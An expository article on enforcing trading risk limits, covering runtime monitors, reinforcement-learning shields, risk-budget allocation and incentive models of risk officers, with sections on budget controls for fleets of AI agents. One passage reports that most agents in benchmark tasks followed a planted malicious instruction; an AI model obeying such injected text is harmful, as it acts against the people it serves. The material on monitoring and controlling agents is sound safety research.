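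With a 4 p.m. deadline, a violation happens at a definite moment, so the rule becomes a safety property. Schneider's monitor still could not enforce it. He discusses a similar rule, that a computer system must never deny a user some resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. He notes that halting the program would not prevent a violation, because "the passage of time cannot be stopped". In Ramadge and Wonham's terms, the last clock tick before the close is an uncontrollable event that leads to a violation.

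The officer could work backwards, as with the position limit, and refuse to let the trader buy shares unless a hedge is already in place. He would also have to stop her from closing the hedge while she still holds the shares. This works up to a point, but she has an unhedged short position until she buys the shares, and the lender of the shorted shares may demand them back, which is another event the officer can't refuse.

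Schneider mentions that his own rule becomes enforceable if it counts the program's steps instead of seconds, because a halted program takes no more steps. The equivalent for the trader would be a duty to hedge within ten orders of buying. After nine orders without a hedge, the officer would refuse everything except a hedge. But the trader could obey this rule without making the firm any safer, by sending no more orders and keeping the unhedged shares overnight.

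Forced closing deals with the deadline better. At 3.30 p.m. the officer can start selling any shares that are still unhedged, and if the sale goes through in time, the book has no unhedged shares at the close. But it may have no shares at all. If the board wants the book to end the day holding both the shares and the hedge, it needs someone who can open positions.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) examines monitors that can do more than halt a program. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions while the program continues. An insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do all three. How much the extra powers help depends on whether the monitor may delay actions.

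If a monitor must let each action of a rule-abiding program through before it looks at the next, and the program may attempt any sequence of actions, then all four kinds of monitor can enforce only safety properties. If the monitor may instead hold actions back, provided the final result is equivalent to what the program attempted, an edit automaton can enforce any rule about a finite sequence of actions. It suppresses actions until the sequence so far satisfies the rule, then puts them back in. In one example, customers in a market must pay for the apples they take, and the monitor lets the taking and the payment through only as a pair.

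A firm could treat hedges the same way. Its order program would hold the trader's purchase until she sent the hedge, then release both. The officer would not be opening a position of his own, since both orders are hers and he decides only when they are released. But by then the price she wanted may no longer be available. Ligatti and colleagues say the stricter standard is often the right one when any delay would change what an action means, as it would in most trading. Their result also covers only the actions of the monitored program. An edit automaton can hold back an order but can't stop the market from falling, so it doesn't help with the $100 million limit.

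### Shields for learning agents

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It tries bad actions as well as good ones while learning, so researchers needed a way to prevent the dangerous ones without knowing how the agent chooses. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed putting a second program, called a shield, between the agent and its environment.

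The designers start with a safety rule and a rough model of how the environment can behave. An algorithm treats these as a game in which the environment makes the worst moves the model allows, and finds every state from which the agent can stay safe forever. The shield then permits only actions that are sure to lead to one of those states. As in Ramadge and Wonham's theory, the shield has to act before the danger arrives. The paper compares this to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge.

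The main example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. While the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in each second and possibly none flow out. Once the agent opens the valve, it must stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear. Opening it could therefore add 6 litres before the agent can close it, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93. This is the same kind of buffer as the $90.9 million.

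The shield also makes sure the valve opens when the water is too low, and it does this by refusal alone. The agent has to choose between "open" and "close" every second, so removing "close" leaves only "open". A human trader can always choose to send no order, which an officer can't refuse. A firm that builds its own trading agent could take that option away by requiring the agent to submit a choice at every check, with "hold" as one of the choices. It could then strike "hold" and "buy" from the list whenever the position exceeds $90.9 million. The agent would have to sell down to that level, so the veto would have the same effect as forced closing, as long as the agent keeps responding and the market can absorb the sale.

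Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a shield that checks each action after the agent chooses it and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. If the agent has ranked its preferred actions, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. Otherwise, it can pick any safe action. In a trading firm, the designers would have to restrict the replacements to smaller orders and sales of existing positions, because the shield might otherwise open a new position as a hedge. The shield also has to stay on after training, because the agent may still choose unsafe actions.

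The paper proves that the shield keeps the agent within the rule and interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. Both guarantees depend on the model being right. The inflow of a tank has a physical maximum, but the 10% bound on the share price was only an assumption. If the price jumps 15%, a position of $90.9 million becomes $104.5 million, and the proof no longer applies.

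Shields can also use probabilities instead of firm bounds. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests several such shields in small grid worlds and compares them with unshielded training. In one world the agent has to cross slippery ground without falling into lava, and in another it has to avoid an adversary. The researchers calculated the shields before training and set them to different risk thresholds. For the world with the adversary, they assumed worst-case behavior by the adversary. The agent could then concentrate on its task instead of learning by trial and error how to avoid capture.

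A trading firm that sets such a threshold must decide what period it covers. The lava test is about the chance of ever falling in, which can be far higher than the chance at any single step. Suppose a rise of more than 10% has a 1% chance on any day, independently of other days, and the book always starts the day at $90.9 million. The chance of at least one breach in 100 trading days is then 63%. To reduce that to 1%, the officer would need a buffer against price rises that have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance on any given day. Ten years of daily prices contain only about 2,500 observations, so he would have to guess how large such a rise might be.

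## How is a risk limit divided among nested books?

The $100 million limit in the last section applied to a single book. A firm with many books has to divide its overall limit into a risk budget for each desk, and then divide each desk's budget among its books. The obvious method is to choose budgets that add up to the limit being divided. For example, a desk with a VaR limit of $1 million might give four books $250,000 each. Each officer then watches only his own book, but the desk's VaR can exceed $1 million even if all four books stay within budget.

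### When child budgets do not add up

Suppose two traders each hold a bond with a 4% chance of defaulting and losing $100, and the defaults are independent. Each book has a 95% VaR of zero, because the chance of a loss is below 5%. But the chance that at least one bond defaults is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the two books together have a VaR of $100. If each book had its own risk officer with a VaR budget of zero, neither officer would have a reason to refuse the trade. With twenty such traders, each book would still have a VaR of zero, but the firm's VaR would be $200. The risk analyst David Harper credits the two-bond example to Dowd in the forum thread *VaR Coherence*.

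Expected shortfall gives a more sensible answer. For one bond, the worst 5% of cases are the 4% in which it defaults and another 1% in which it loses nothing, so the average loss is $80. For the pair, the worst 5% are the 0.16% in which both default and the 4.84% in which one does, so the average loss is $103.20. That is less than the $160 the officers would get by adding their two figures. A desk with an expected shortfall limit of $160 could therefore give each officer a limit of $80 and stay within its own limit.

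A risk measure is subadditive if the risk of two books together is never more than the sum of their separate risks. If *X* and *Y* are the profits and losses of the two books and *ρ* is the measure,

*ρ*(*X* + *Y*) ≤ *ρ*(*X*) + *ρ*(*Y*)

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a risk measure should have and calls a measure with all four "coherent". The properties are subadditivity, that doubling a book doubles its risk, that a book which never does worse than another is no riskier, and that adding cash to a book lowers its risk by the same amount. Expected shortfall is coherent. VaR has every property except subadditivity.

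Subadditivity lets the officers work independently. If the child budgets add up to the parent's limit and every child complies, the parent complies too, however the books move together. The same holds at every level up to the whole firm. VaR doesn't guarantee this, so someone must also measure the parent. Heath, in a talk also called *Coherent Measures of Risk*, went further and said that VaR "does not allow risk limits to be allocated among activities in a firm".

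That seems too strong for most trading books. In *Subadditivity Re–Examined*, Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005) prove that VaR is subadditive for sufficiently rare losses unless enormous losses are so likely that the average return isn't defined. Returns on most financial assets are nowhere near that extreme. When they fitted a model to four and a half years of daily returns on Microsoft and Goldman Sachs shares and simulated from it, subadditivity almost never failed.

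The exceptions they list are assets that barely move most of the time and occasionally jump, such as pegged currencies, short-term risky bonds and some options. Raising the confidence level doesn't solve the problem. At 99%, each of the two bonds has a VaR of $100 and so does the pair, but if each bond had a 0.9% chance of default, the pair's VaR would again exceed the sum of the two separate VaRs. A firm can probably divide a VaR limit among ordinary share-trading books without much trouble, but it would be unwise to do so among books that sell options, especially since a trader with a VaR budget has a reason to look for risks that don't use it up.

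### Why firms hand out more than the limit

Budgets that add up to the parent's limit are safe with a subadditive measure, but they leave much of the limit unused. Suppose a desk splits a VaR limit of 22 (in any currency) equally among three books, giving each a budget of about 7.3. The books' returns are normally distributed, so VaR is subadditive. If all three traders use their full budgets and each pair of books has a correlation of 0.3, the desk's VaR is 16.1, or 73% of its limit. With nine books at the same correlation, the desk would use 61%. As the number of books grows, the share approaches the square root of the correlation, or 55%.

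Straßberger's *Risk Limit Systems and Capital Allocation in Financial Institutions* (2006) cites Perold's report that trading divisions often use only about 30% of the risk capital available to them. If every trader used her whole budget, that would imply an average correlation of about 0.09 among a large number of books. But traders leave some of their own budgets unused, as the carmaker trader did, so the true correlation could be higher.

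A desk that wants to use its whole limit has to hand out more than it has. Straßberger combines the VaRs of the child books with the formula

total VaR = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ VaRᵢ VaRⱼ)

where *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between books *i* and *j*. If each of the three books has a budget of 10, the desk has handed out 30 against a limit of 22. At a correlation of 0.3, the total is √(300 + 180) = 21.9, so the desk is just within its limit. The trouble is that correlations change:

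| Correlation between each pair | Desk VaR if each book uses 10 | Largest equal budgets that keep the desk at 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.3 | 12.7 |
| 0.3 | 21.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.6 | 25.7 | 8.6 |
| 0.9 | 29.0 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |

If the correlation rises to 0.9, the desk's VaR rises to 29, almost a third over its limit, although every book is still within its budget. The officers for the three books have no breach to act on. No order caused the rise, so the desk's officer can't undo it with a veto and has to force sales. Returning to 22 means shrinking all three books by about 24%, or one of them by much more, even though their traders have followed the rules. Correlations also tend to jump in a crisis, when selling costs most.

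Straßberger concludes that a firm whose correlations are unstable or unknown must choose between using its risk capital fully and keeping strictly to its limits. Setting budgets for a correlation of 0.9 would protect the desk in this example, but the desk would then use only three-quarters of its limit at a correlation of 0.3. The board should decide how much profit to give up for that protection.

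### How much risk does each book contribute?

The firm could also set budgets according to how much each book adds to the total risk. Suppose a firm has a metals book with a VaR of $300,000 and a currency book with a VaR of $400,000. If their returns are normal and independent, the firm's VaR is √(300,000² + 400,000²) = $500,000. The firm then has to work out how much of that $500,000 comes from each book.

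One could measure a book's share of the firm's VaR by removing the book and seeing how far the total falls. Without the metals book, the total would fall from $500,000 to $400,000, so that book accounts for $100,000. By the same method, the currency book accounts for $200,000. The remaining $200,000 is not assigned to any book.

Euler allocation, named after the mathematician Leonhard Euler, avoids the gap by considering a very small change in each book. Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, defines the contribution of book *i* as

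*ρ*(*X*ᵢ | *X*) = d*ρ*(*X* + *hX*ᵢ)/d*h* at *h* = 0

where *X* is the profit and loss of the whole firm and *X*ᵢ that of the book. This is the rate at which total risk rises as the book grows. If doubling every position doubles the firm's risk, these contributions always add up to the total. With normal returns, a book's contribution is its own VaR multiplied by its correlation with the firm. The metals book has a correlation of 0.6 with the firm and the currency book 0.8, so they contribute $180,000 and $320,000.

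These figures also help the firm decide which book should grow. Suppose the metals book makes $27,000 on an average day and the currency book $40,000:

| | Metals | Currency | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR alone | $300,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| Euler contribution | $180,000 | $320,000 | $500,000 |
| Average daily profit | $27,000 | $40,000 | $67,000 |
| Profit as a share of VaR alone | 9.0% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
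| Profit as a share of contribution | 15.0% | 12.5% | 13.4% |

The currency book earns more for its risk than the metals book when each is judged alone. But enlarging the currency book by a tenth would lower the firm's ratio of profit to VaR from 13.40% to 13.33%, whereas enlarging the metals book by a tenth would raise it to 13.44%. Tasche shows that, for any smooth risk measure, Euler contributions are the only risk contributions that always correctly show whether a small change in a book's size would raise or lower the firm's ratio of profit to risk. *Coherent allocation of risk capital* uses game theory to study how to share the benefit of diversification fairly among the books.

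Under expected shortfall, each book's contribution is its average loss on the firm's worst days, such as the worst five of the last hundred. *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for capital allocation under copula-dependent risk models* (2014) confirms that a nested bank gets the same result whether it allocates to business units first and then divides each unit's share, or allocates directly to the lowest level. But each unit has to use the bank's worst days when dividing its share, because its own worst days may be different.

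A book that made money on the firm's worst days gets a negative contribution. *Capital allocation under the Fundamental Review of Trading Book* (2018), which applies the method to the Basel Committee's newer market risk rules, notes that this can happen when books hedge each other. If one book is long $100 million of share A and another is short $50 million of share B, the earlier pair with a correlation of 0.9, their combined volatility is $11.8 million. The first book contributes $18.6 million and the second contributes minus $6.8 million.

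If the firm turned those contributions into budgets, the second trader would have to keep her short position to stay within hers. Her officer could refuse an order to close the position, but he couldn't open a new one if the lender recalled the shares.

Tasche also mentions Schwaiger's 2006 objection that Euler allocation does not suit the decentralised risk management of large institutions. One difficulty is that a book's contribution depends on what everyone else holds. If the correlation between the metals and currency books rose from 0 to 0.5, the metals book's contribution would rise from $180,000 to $247,000 even if nobody traded. Its officer could not calculate this increase from his own records, and the trader could not have prevented it. Budgets for stand-alone risk are easier to understand and enforce, though they do not account for the benefit of diversification.

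### Letting desks trade their limits

Even with a good measure of risk contributions, the firm has to decide how much of the limit each desk gets. Cherny and Madan, in *Coherent Measurement of Factor Risks*, describe the usual process as largely political. Managers look at how each desk has performed, decide which ones should grow and set limits to match. They can't calculate the best division because traders know more about their own markets, which is also why the firm needs separate desks instead of having head office choose every position.

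Practitioners have suggested letting the desks buy and sell limits among themselves, so that a desk with room to spare can sell it to one that has better uses for it. Cherny and Madan ask whether this would lead to the positions that head office would choose if it had all the desks' information. Their answer depends on what the limits measure:

- If each desk has a limit on its stand-alone risk, trading limits does not generally produce the best total, because a desk gets no credit for diversifying the firm.
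- If each desk has a limit on its contribution to the firm's risk, trading does produce the best total, whatever limits the desks start with.

Contribution limits that the desks cannot trade may also fail, because a very profitable desk may start with too little.

In the metals and currency example, suppose the firm keeps its total limit at $500,000 and the two desks start with their Euler contributions of $180,000 and $320,000. The metals desk earns more per dollar of contribution, so it buys $43,800 of limit from the currency desk at about 13.5 cents a day per dollar, or about $5,900 a day in total. The desks stop trading there because both now earn exactly that price on each extra dollar of risk they contribute. The trade raises the firm's average profit from $67,000 to $67,300.

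If each desk had started with $250,000, the metals desk would have sold $26,200 of limit for about $3,500 a day instead. The firm would have ended up with the same positions and total profit. The starting limits affect only how the desks share that profit.

The theorem has several assumptions. The risk measure must be coherent, which rules out VaR in general, though not in this example with normal returns. Every possible position must carry some risk, and its expected profit must grow in proportion to its size, so there can be no trading costs. The solution can't lie at the edge of what a desk may hold. At the solution, exactly one worst-case scenario must determine the firm's risk under each limit. Each desk must also treat the price of limits as given, which is reasonable with fifty desks but not with two, since either could hold out for a better price. The theorem describes where trading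 stops but doesn't show that real desks would get there.

The best total also depends on the accuracy of the traders' forecasts, because the model uses each desk's own estimate of its expected profits. An overconfident trader would bid the most for limits. A trader with a one-sided bonus might too, although charging her book for the limit would reduce her bonus in good years.

Cherny and Madan offer a practical way to keep risk contributions up to date. Each night the central desk finds the past days that would have been bad for the firm's current portfolio and publishes the list. In the morning, any desk can estimate a trade's contribution by averaging the trade's result over those days. An officer could use the same list to check orders without knowing whether a trade was likely to be profitable. Letting desks trade limits with each other therefore fits well with a risk function that can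 only refuse and reduce, because the traders decide how the limit is divided and the officers only enforce the total.

### A manager agent that reallocates budgets

Some researchers have given the job of dividing a budget to an AI agent. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HedgeAgents*, built a simulated fund from four agents, each running on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Three of them trade Bitcoin, the shares in the Dow Jones index and foreign currencies. The fourth is the manager. Every 30 days the traders report their profits to the manager and ask for a budget, giving reasons. The manager estimates the future return on each asset, and the system then chooses the budget shares *w* that maximise

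expected return − *λ*₁ × volatility − *λ*₂ × expected shortfall

The shares must add up to 1 and none may be negative. The two *λ* values determine how heavily risk counts against return.

The manager here is dividing money rather than a risk limit. Risk lowers an allocation's score, but a high enough expected return can outweigh any amount of risk, so the fund has no limit on risk that an officer could enforce. The manager is also responsible for both returns and risk, two jobs that banks try to keep separate.

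In a simulation on prices from 2021 to 2023, the system returned 71.6% a year with the budget meetings and 44.6% without them. The meetings also raised volatility and probably made the worst drawdown slightly deeper. That drawdown was 12.0% without the meetings. For the full system, the paper gives 14.2% in two places and 8.7% in another, but the percentage changes in its text match 14.2%. The meetings raised the Sharpe ratio only from 2.24 to 2.41, so much of the extra return seems to have come from taking more risk.

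The system holds a separate emergency meeting when prices move more than 5% in a day or 10% in three days, at which the manager and the other traders advise the trader in trouble. Removing this meeting raised the worst drawdown to 24.4%, which suggests that a monthly budget reacts too slowly to control losses by itself.

The high returns warrant some caution because the agents ran on a November 2023 version of GPT-4, trained on text written up to April 2023. That text may have included the outcomes of most of the test period. A later test avoids this problem, and in it the system returned 68% over the first three quarters of 2024. But Li and colleagues do not report a 2024 result without the budget meetings.

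### One account for a whole fleet

A firm can also check every action against the parent's limit at the moment an agent proposes it. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, a paper with Laurent Bindschaedler, designs such a system for fleets of AI agents that spend money or take other actions that are hard to undo. Each agent belongs to a workflow, a group of agents on a common task, and each workflow belongs to a tenant, the organisation that bears the losses. These correspond to a book, a desk and a firm. Each of the three has an account with its own budget, and the system handles a proposed purchase as follows:

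1. A pricing program that the agent can't influence calculates a charge, which is the loss likely to remain after any refund or resale.
2. The system adds this charge to what the agent's account has already spent or reserved, and does the same for the workflow and the tenant. If any of the three totals would exceed its budget, it refuses the purchase.
3. Otherwise it reserves the charge in all three accounts. It confirms the reservation if the purchase goes through and cancels it if not.

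The second and third steps happen as one indivisible operation. Otherwise two agents could both see that the tenant had $10,000 left and both spend it.

A simulation tested the idea on fifty purchasing agents. Each agent could spend up to $50,000 per purchase, with a cap on how often it could buy, and the tenant could tolerate $250,000 of unrecovered losses. A purchase lost 25% of its value on average, but the system charged 52% against the budget, a loss that only one purchase in twenty would exceed. A $30,000 purchase therefore used $15,600 of the budget. Partway through each run, a price alert made every agent a hundred times more likely to buy.

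With only the agents' own caps in place, the fleet exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs, although every purchase was within its cap. The researchers then changed the size of the fleet and kept the tolerance at $250,000:

| Agents | Average loss with agent caps only | Average loss with shared accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within tolerance | About 0.48 times tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 times tolerance | About 0.48 times tolerance |
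| 200 | 9.7 times tolerance | About 0.48 times tolerance |
| 1,000 | 48 times tolerance | About 0.48 times tolerance |

The rise in the middle column is partly a result of the design. Fifty caps of $50,000 allow $2.5 million of purchases in a single round, ten times the tolerance, and a thousand allow $50 million. A careful firm would lower the caps as it added agents. But lower caps would restrict every agent on ordinary days too, whereas the shared account lets any agent use whatever room the others have left. Over-allocation is much less dangerous when the system checks the parent's account before every action, although it will then refuse some agents that are within their own budgets.

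The study also tested a circuit breaker, which stops the whole fleet once observed losses reach the tolerance. Losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when the breaker registered them instantly, and at 2.2 times when it registered them 50 time steps late. By then the agents had already made the purchases, so stopping them could not recover the money.

The shared account blocks useful work as well as harmful work. It let through all the routine purchases before the price alert but only 14% of those during it. After the alert, the budget was spent, so routine purchases had to wait until the next period. When a supervisor could approve a limited number of extra purchases, 93% of purchases after the alert went ahead, which added $75,000 of recorded exposure. Doubling the budget instead also let more purchases through, but the fleet then exceeded the tolerance in up to a third of runs.

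Giving each workflow its own budget also helps protect the tenant's other workflows. When a rogue workflow used up the tenant's shared budget, a normal one completed only 48% of its purchases. Capping each workflow at 60% of the tenant's budget raised that to 89%. Two such caps add up to 120%, but the tenant's account still limited total spending to the tenant's budget.

A trading firm would have to change how the system sets its charges. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler add up the charges, so a hedge would use more of the budget instead of freeing some. A charge based on the 95th percentile would also be zero for a bond with a 4% chance of default, so the fleet could buy those bonds without limit. The researchers acknowledge that VaR is not subadditive and say their design could use another measure.

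The more serious failure in their own tests came from correlation. The charge of 52% assumed that agents would recover three-quarters of each purchase on average, but when many agents buy the same thing at once, they may all have trouble reselling it. The researchers reran the simulation with a price alert that also cut average recovery to a quarter for purchases made while it lasted. The fleet then exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs while still within budget according to its accounts. Raising the charges once the alert began helped only if the system detected the alert almost immediately. In an alert lasting 50 steps, a delay of five steps still left 39% of runs over the tolerance, and a delay of ten steps was no better than never detecting the alert.

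Correlated behavior may be common among AI agents. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 records of agents working on two public sets of test tasks. In one set, many agents read material containing a planted malicious instruction. On average, 84% of the agents that met the same instruction took the same outside action, despite working on different tasks. These were office and customer service tasks, not trades, and a planted instruction is an unusually strong common influence. Still, fifty copies of one trading agent reading the same news could easily make the same trade. Until a firm has evidence that its agents behave differently from one another, dividing the limit as if their correlation were 1 would be safer. In the three-book example, that means budgets of 7.3 instead of 10.

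## Does the prospect of a veto change what a trader proposes?

The limits described so far act on trades already proposed, but a trader who expects a refusal may propose something else. That change won't appear in the officer's record of refusals. The veto does more good than the record suggests if she drops her worst ideas, and less if she learns to present bad ideas so that they pass. Economists have modelled both responses, and studies of bank lending have found signs of both.

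### A choice between two trades

Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Financial Risk Management*, model a trader who picks one of two assets and a risk officer who can only approve or refuse her choice. Suppose interest rates are equally likely to fall or rise, and the trader can make one of two bets:

| | Rates fall | Rates rise |
|---|---|---|
| Trade 1 | +$6 million | −$5.8 million |
| Trade 2 | −$0.8 million | +$1 million |

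Each trade makes $100,000 on average, but trade 1 is much riskier. Events then run in this order:

1. News arrives that points to one outcome. Everyone sees it, and it is right with probability *μ*, which is more than a half.
2. The trader proposes trade 1 or trade 2.
3. The officer learns *c*, the cost of the capital that the trade would use, and approves or refuses. This cost stands for the other investments he would have to turn down.
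4. Rates move, and the trader and the officer receive their rewards.

The other symbols describe those rewards:

- *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the gains when each trade succeeds, here $6 million and $1 million.
- *g*(*R*) is what the trader receives from a gain of *R*. She receives nothing if the trade loses money or the officer refuses it.
- *h*(*R*) is the officer's benefit from approving a trade that gains *R*. He gets no benefit from a trade that loses money, and he bears the cost *c* of any trade he approves.
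- *F*(*x*) is the probability that *c* is below *x*.

Suppose the news points to rising rates, so the firm would want trade 2. That trade succeeds with probability *μ*, so the officer expects a benefit of *μh*(*R*₂) and approves if *c* is lower. Trade 1 succeeds only with probability 1 − *μ*. The trader proposes trade 2 if

*μF*(*μh*(*R*₂))*g*(*R*₂) > (1 − *μ*)*F*((1 − *μ*)*h*(*R*₁))*g*(*R*₁)

Each side of the condition multiplies the chance that the trade succeeds, the chance that the officer approves it and the trader's reward. The paper's first proposition is that if this condition holds, the trader always proposes the trade that the news favours. If it doesn't, she proposes trade 1 whatever the news. When the news points to falling rates, both the news and her bonus favour trade 1.

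### How much temptation can a veto overcome?

Let *c* be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so that *F*(*x*) = *x*. The officer gets the same benefit, *h* = 0.5, from a success of either trade. The trader's bonus is 10% of any profit, which is $100,000 on trade 2 and $600,000 on trade 1. In units of $100,000, *g*(*R*₂) is 1 and *g*(*R*₁) is 6. If the news points to rising rates and is right 80% of the time, she faces these choices:

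| | Trade 2 | Trade 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of approval | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Reward if it succeeds | 1 | 6 |
| Expected reward | 0.32 | 0.12 |

She proposes trade 2. Trade 1 has an expected reward of 0.02 for each unit of *g*(*R*₁), so she would propose it only if she valued its gain at more than 0.32/0.02 = 16 times the gain on trade 2.

Without the officer, she would compare 0.8 with 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 and choose trade 1. The tipping point would be only 4, which is the odds that the news is right (0.8/0.2). The veto squares those odds because a trade that is a quarter as likely to succeed is also a quarter as likely to get approval.

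The firm benefits mostly from the change in what she proposes. With this news, trade 1 loses an average of $3.44 million. If she proposed it anyway and the officer refused nine times out of ten, the average loss per opportunity would fall to $344,000. Because she proposes trade 2 instead, and he approves it 40% of the time, the firm makes an average of $256,000 before the cost of capital.

Poorer information weakens the threat of a veto considerably. If the news is right only 60% of the time, the officer approves trade 2 with probability 0.3 and trade 1 with probability 0.2. The trader's expected reward per unit of bonus is then 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for trade 2 and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for trade 1. She prefers trade 1 if its bonus is more than 0.18/0.08 = 2.25 times as large, so a bonus six times as large outweighs the risk of refusal. The officer blocks 80% of her proposals without changing what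 she proposes.

These figures also depend on how the cost of capital varies. If low costs were more common, with *F*(*x*) = √*x*, the tipping point at 80% precision would be 8 instead of 16. If capital always cost nothing, the risk officer would approve everything and the trader would choose as if he weren't there.

### Pay, risk and the price of capital

Landier and colleagues' second proposition lists three changes that make the trader less likely to follow the news. One is a bonus that rises faster at high profits. In the example, if she received 10% of the first $1 million and 30% of the rest, trade 1 would pay her $1.6 million, 16 times as much as trade 2. Doubling her share of every profit would change nothing, because trade 1 would still pay her six times as much as trade 2.

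The tipping point also depends on the officer's pay. If he gains twice as much when trade 1 succeeds, so that *h*(*R*₁) = 1, he approves it with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1. The trader's expected reward from trade 1 doubles to 0.04 per unit, and the tipping point falls from 16 to 8. If his benefit were proportional to profit, as hers is, *h*(*R*₁) would be 3 and he would approve trade 1 with probability 0.6. The tipping point would then be 2.7, lower than with no officer.

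In the model, the officer still needs some stake in success. If *h* were zero, he would have no reason to approve anything that used capital. He must want good trades without preferring large gains to small ones.

The third change is to make trade 1 riskier. If its gain and loss both grew by $11 million, its average profit would stay the same, but the trader's bonus for a success would be 17 times her bonus on trade 2. She would start proposing trade 1 even when the news was against it, although neither pay formula had changed. Landier and colleagues connect this with the period before the 2008 crisis, when traders earned steady premiums by insuring others against rare events.

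In the third proposition, the firm responds by charging more for the capital behind a bad choice. If the officer faces a surcharge *k* whenever the trade goes against the news, he approves trade 1 with probability *F*((1 − *μ*)*h*(*R*₁) − *k*). At 80% precision, a surcharge of 0.05 halves that probability and raises the tipping point to 32, and a surcharge of 0.1 rules out trade 1. The paper proves that some surcharge is always large enough.

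But the firm must know which choices are bad. At 60% precision, the same surcharge of 0.05 raises the tipping point only from 2.25 to 3. Market prices are a natural basis for the surcharge, but they make it too small when investors are ignoring a risk. Some banks didn't try to set a surcharge at all. In a 2008 report on its losses, which Landier and colleagues quote, UBS admitted that it had passed its cheap funding on to its business units without adjusting for what they did with it.

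### When the trader can reward approval

The fourth proposition concerns collusion. Suppose the trader can offer the officer something worth *w* if he approves trade 1, such as help in getting a better-paid job on the trading floor. At 80% precision, he now approves with probability 0.1 + *w*. Writing *g* for *g*(*R*₁), her expected gain after paying him is 0.2*g* − *w*, so she chooses *w* to maximise

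(0.1 + *w*)(0.2*g* − *w*)

The two brackets have a fixed sum, so their product is largest when each equals (0.1 + 0.2*g*)/2. Colluding is better for her if the square of this exceeds the 0.32 she could expect from trade 2, which requires *g* above about 5.2.

The tipping point therefore falls from 16 to 5.2, not far above the 4 that applies with no officer. With her bonus of 6, she would offer him $55,000, which would raise the chance of approval from 10% to 65%. In the model, she can reward him only for approving trade 1. If she could also reward him for approving trade 2, the tipping point would be 5.5, so this simplification makes little difference.

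Landier and colleagues show that collusion defeats the veto in more cases as the gap between the trader's reward and the officer's widens. Raising *h* from 0.5 to 1 would lift the tipping point to 7, because an officer with more at stake is harder to win over. Collusion has also been reported in practice, in Société Générale's 2008 inquiry into the losses of its trader Jérôme Kerviel.

### Asking again

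The trader in the model gets one proposal. If she could try again after a refusal, she might start with trade 1 and keep trade 2 in reserve. Suppose the news is still 80% reliable, the cost of capital changes independently between attempts, and the officer judges each proposal on its own:

| Attempts allowed | Trade 1 comes first if she values its gain more than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 times as much |
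| 2 | 11.2 times |
| 3 | 8.3 times |
| 5 | 5.6 times |
| 10 | 4.1 times |

With a bonus of 6, she proposes the wrong trade first if she has at least five attempts. As the number of attempts grows, the tipping point approaches 4 and the officer's influence disappears, because she can still make the other trade after a refusal.

Bank lending provides evidence of this behaviour. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, by Berg, Puri and Rocholl, examines a bank that approved loans on hard data alone and paid its loan officers for volume. The officers increasingly submitted an application several times to get it over the cut-off, and loans with more attempts were more likely to default. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, describes the manipulation as widespread and estimates that these incentives cut the bank's return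 on equity by 1.5 percentage points. A risk function should therefore count repeated and slightly altered proposals, and treat a long series of them as a warning.

### When refusing is costly

In the model, an officer who refuses a trade gives up only the benefit he might have had from it. Suppose each refusal also involves an argument with the head trader, which the officer would give up 0.1 to avoid. At 80% precision, he then approves trade 2 half the time and trade 1 a fifth of the time, so the tipping point is (0.8 × 0.5)/(0.2 × 0.2) = 10. If avoiding the argument were worth 0.5 to him, the tipping point would be 6.

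Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, examined a large European bank whose arrangements resembled the model. Loan officers earned more when they lent more, while risk managers earned a fixed salary. Applications above a certain risk level needed a risk manager's approval. The risk managers were implicitly committed to accepting some fraction of applications, which kept them from refusing too many, and they approved about 80%.

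Berg compared mortgages just above and just below the threshold for review, and also used a change in the threshold in May 2009. Both methods showed that involving risk managers reduced defaults by more than half.

It would be surprising if refusals alone halved the default rate. Suppose five of 100 applicants would default. To halve the rate by refusing 20, the risk managers would have to catch three of the five, leaving two among the remaining 80. They may have been that perceptive, or loan officers may have stopped submitting some of their worst applications. In slides on the study, Berg compares risk managers to the devil's advocate who argued against candidates for sainthood. He suggests that the advocate's presence was enough to keep bad candidates from coming forward, so few failed. But his estimate covers the whole effect of review and does not separate out deterrence.

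### When the trader supplies the information

Everyone in Landier and colleagues' model sees the same news. In practice, the proposer often provides much of the information that the reviewer uses. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) examines 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. Loan officers proposed each rating based on financial figures and their own answers to seven questions about the client's management and prospects. Most ratings then needed a credit officer's approval.

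Loan officers proposed higher ratings when they needed approval than when they didn't. Credit officers expected this and reversed part of the inflation. More experienced loan officers inflated the components that were hardest to observe, which credit officers were least likely to correct. Review did not make the ratings more informative.

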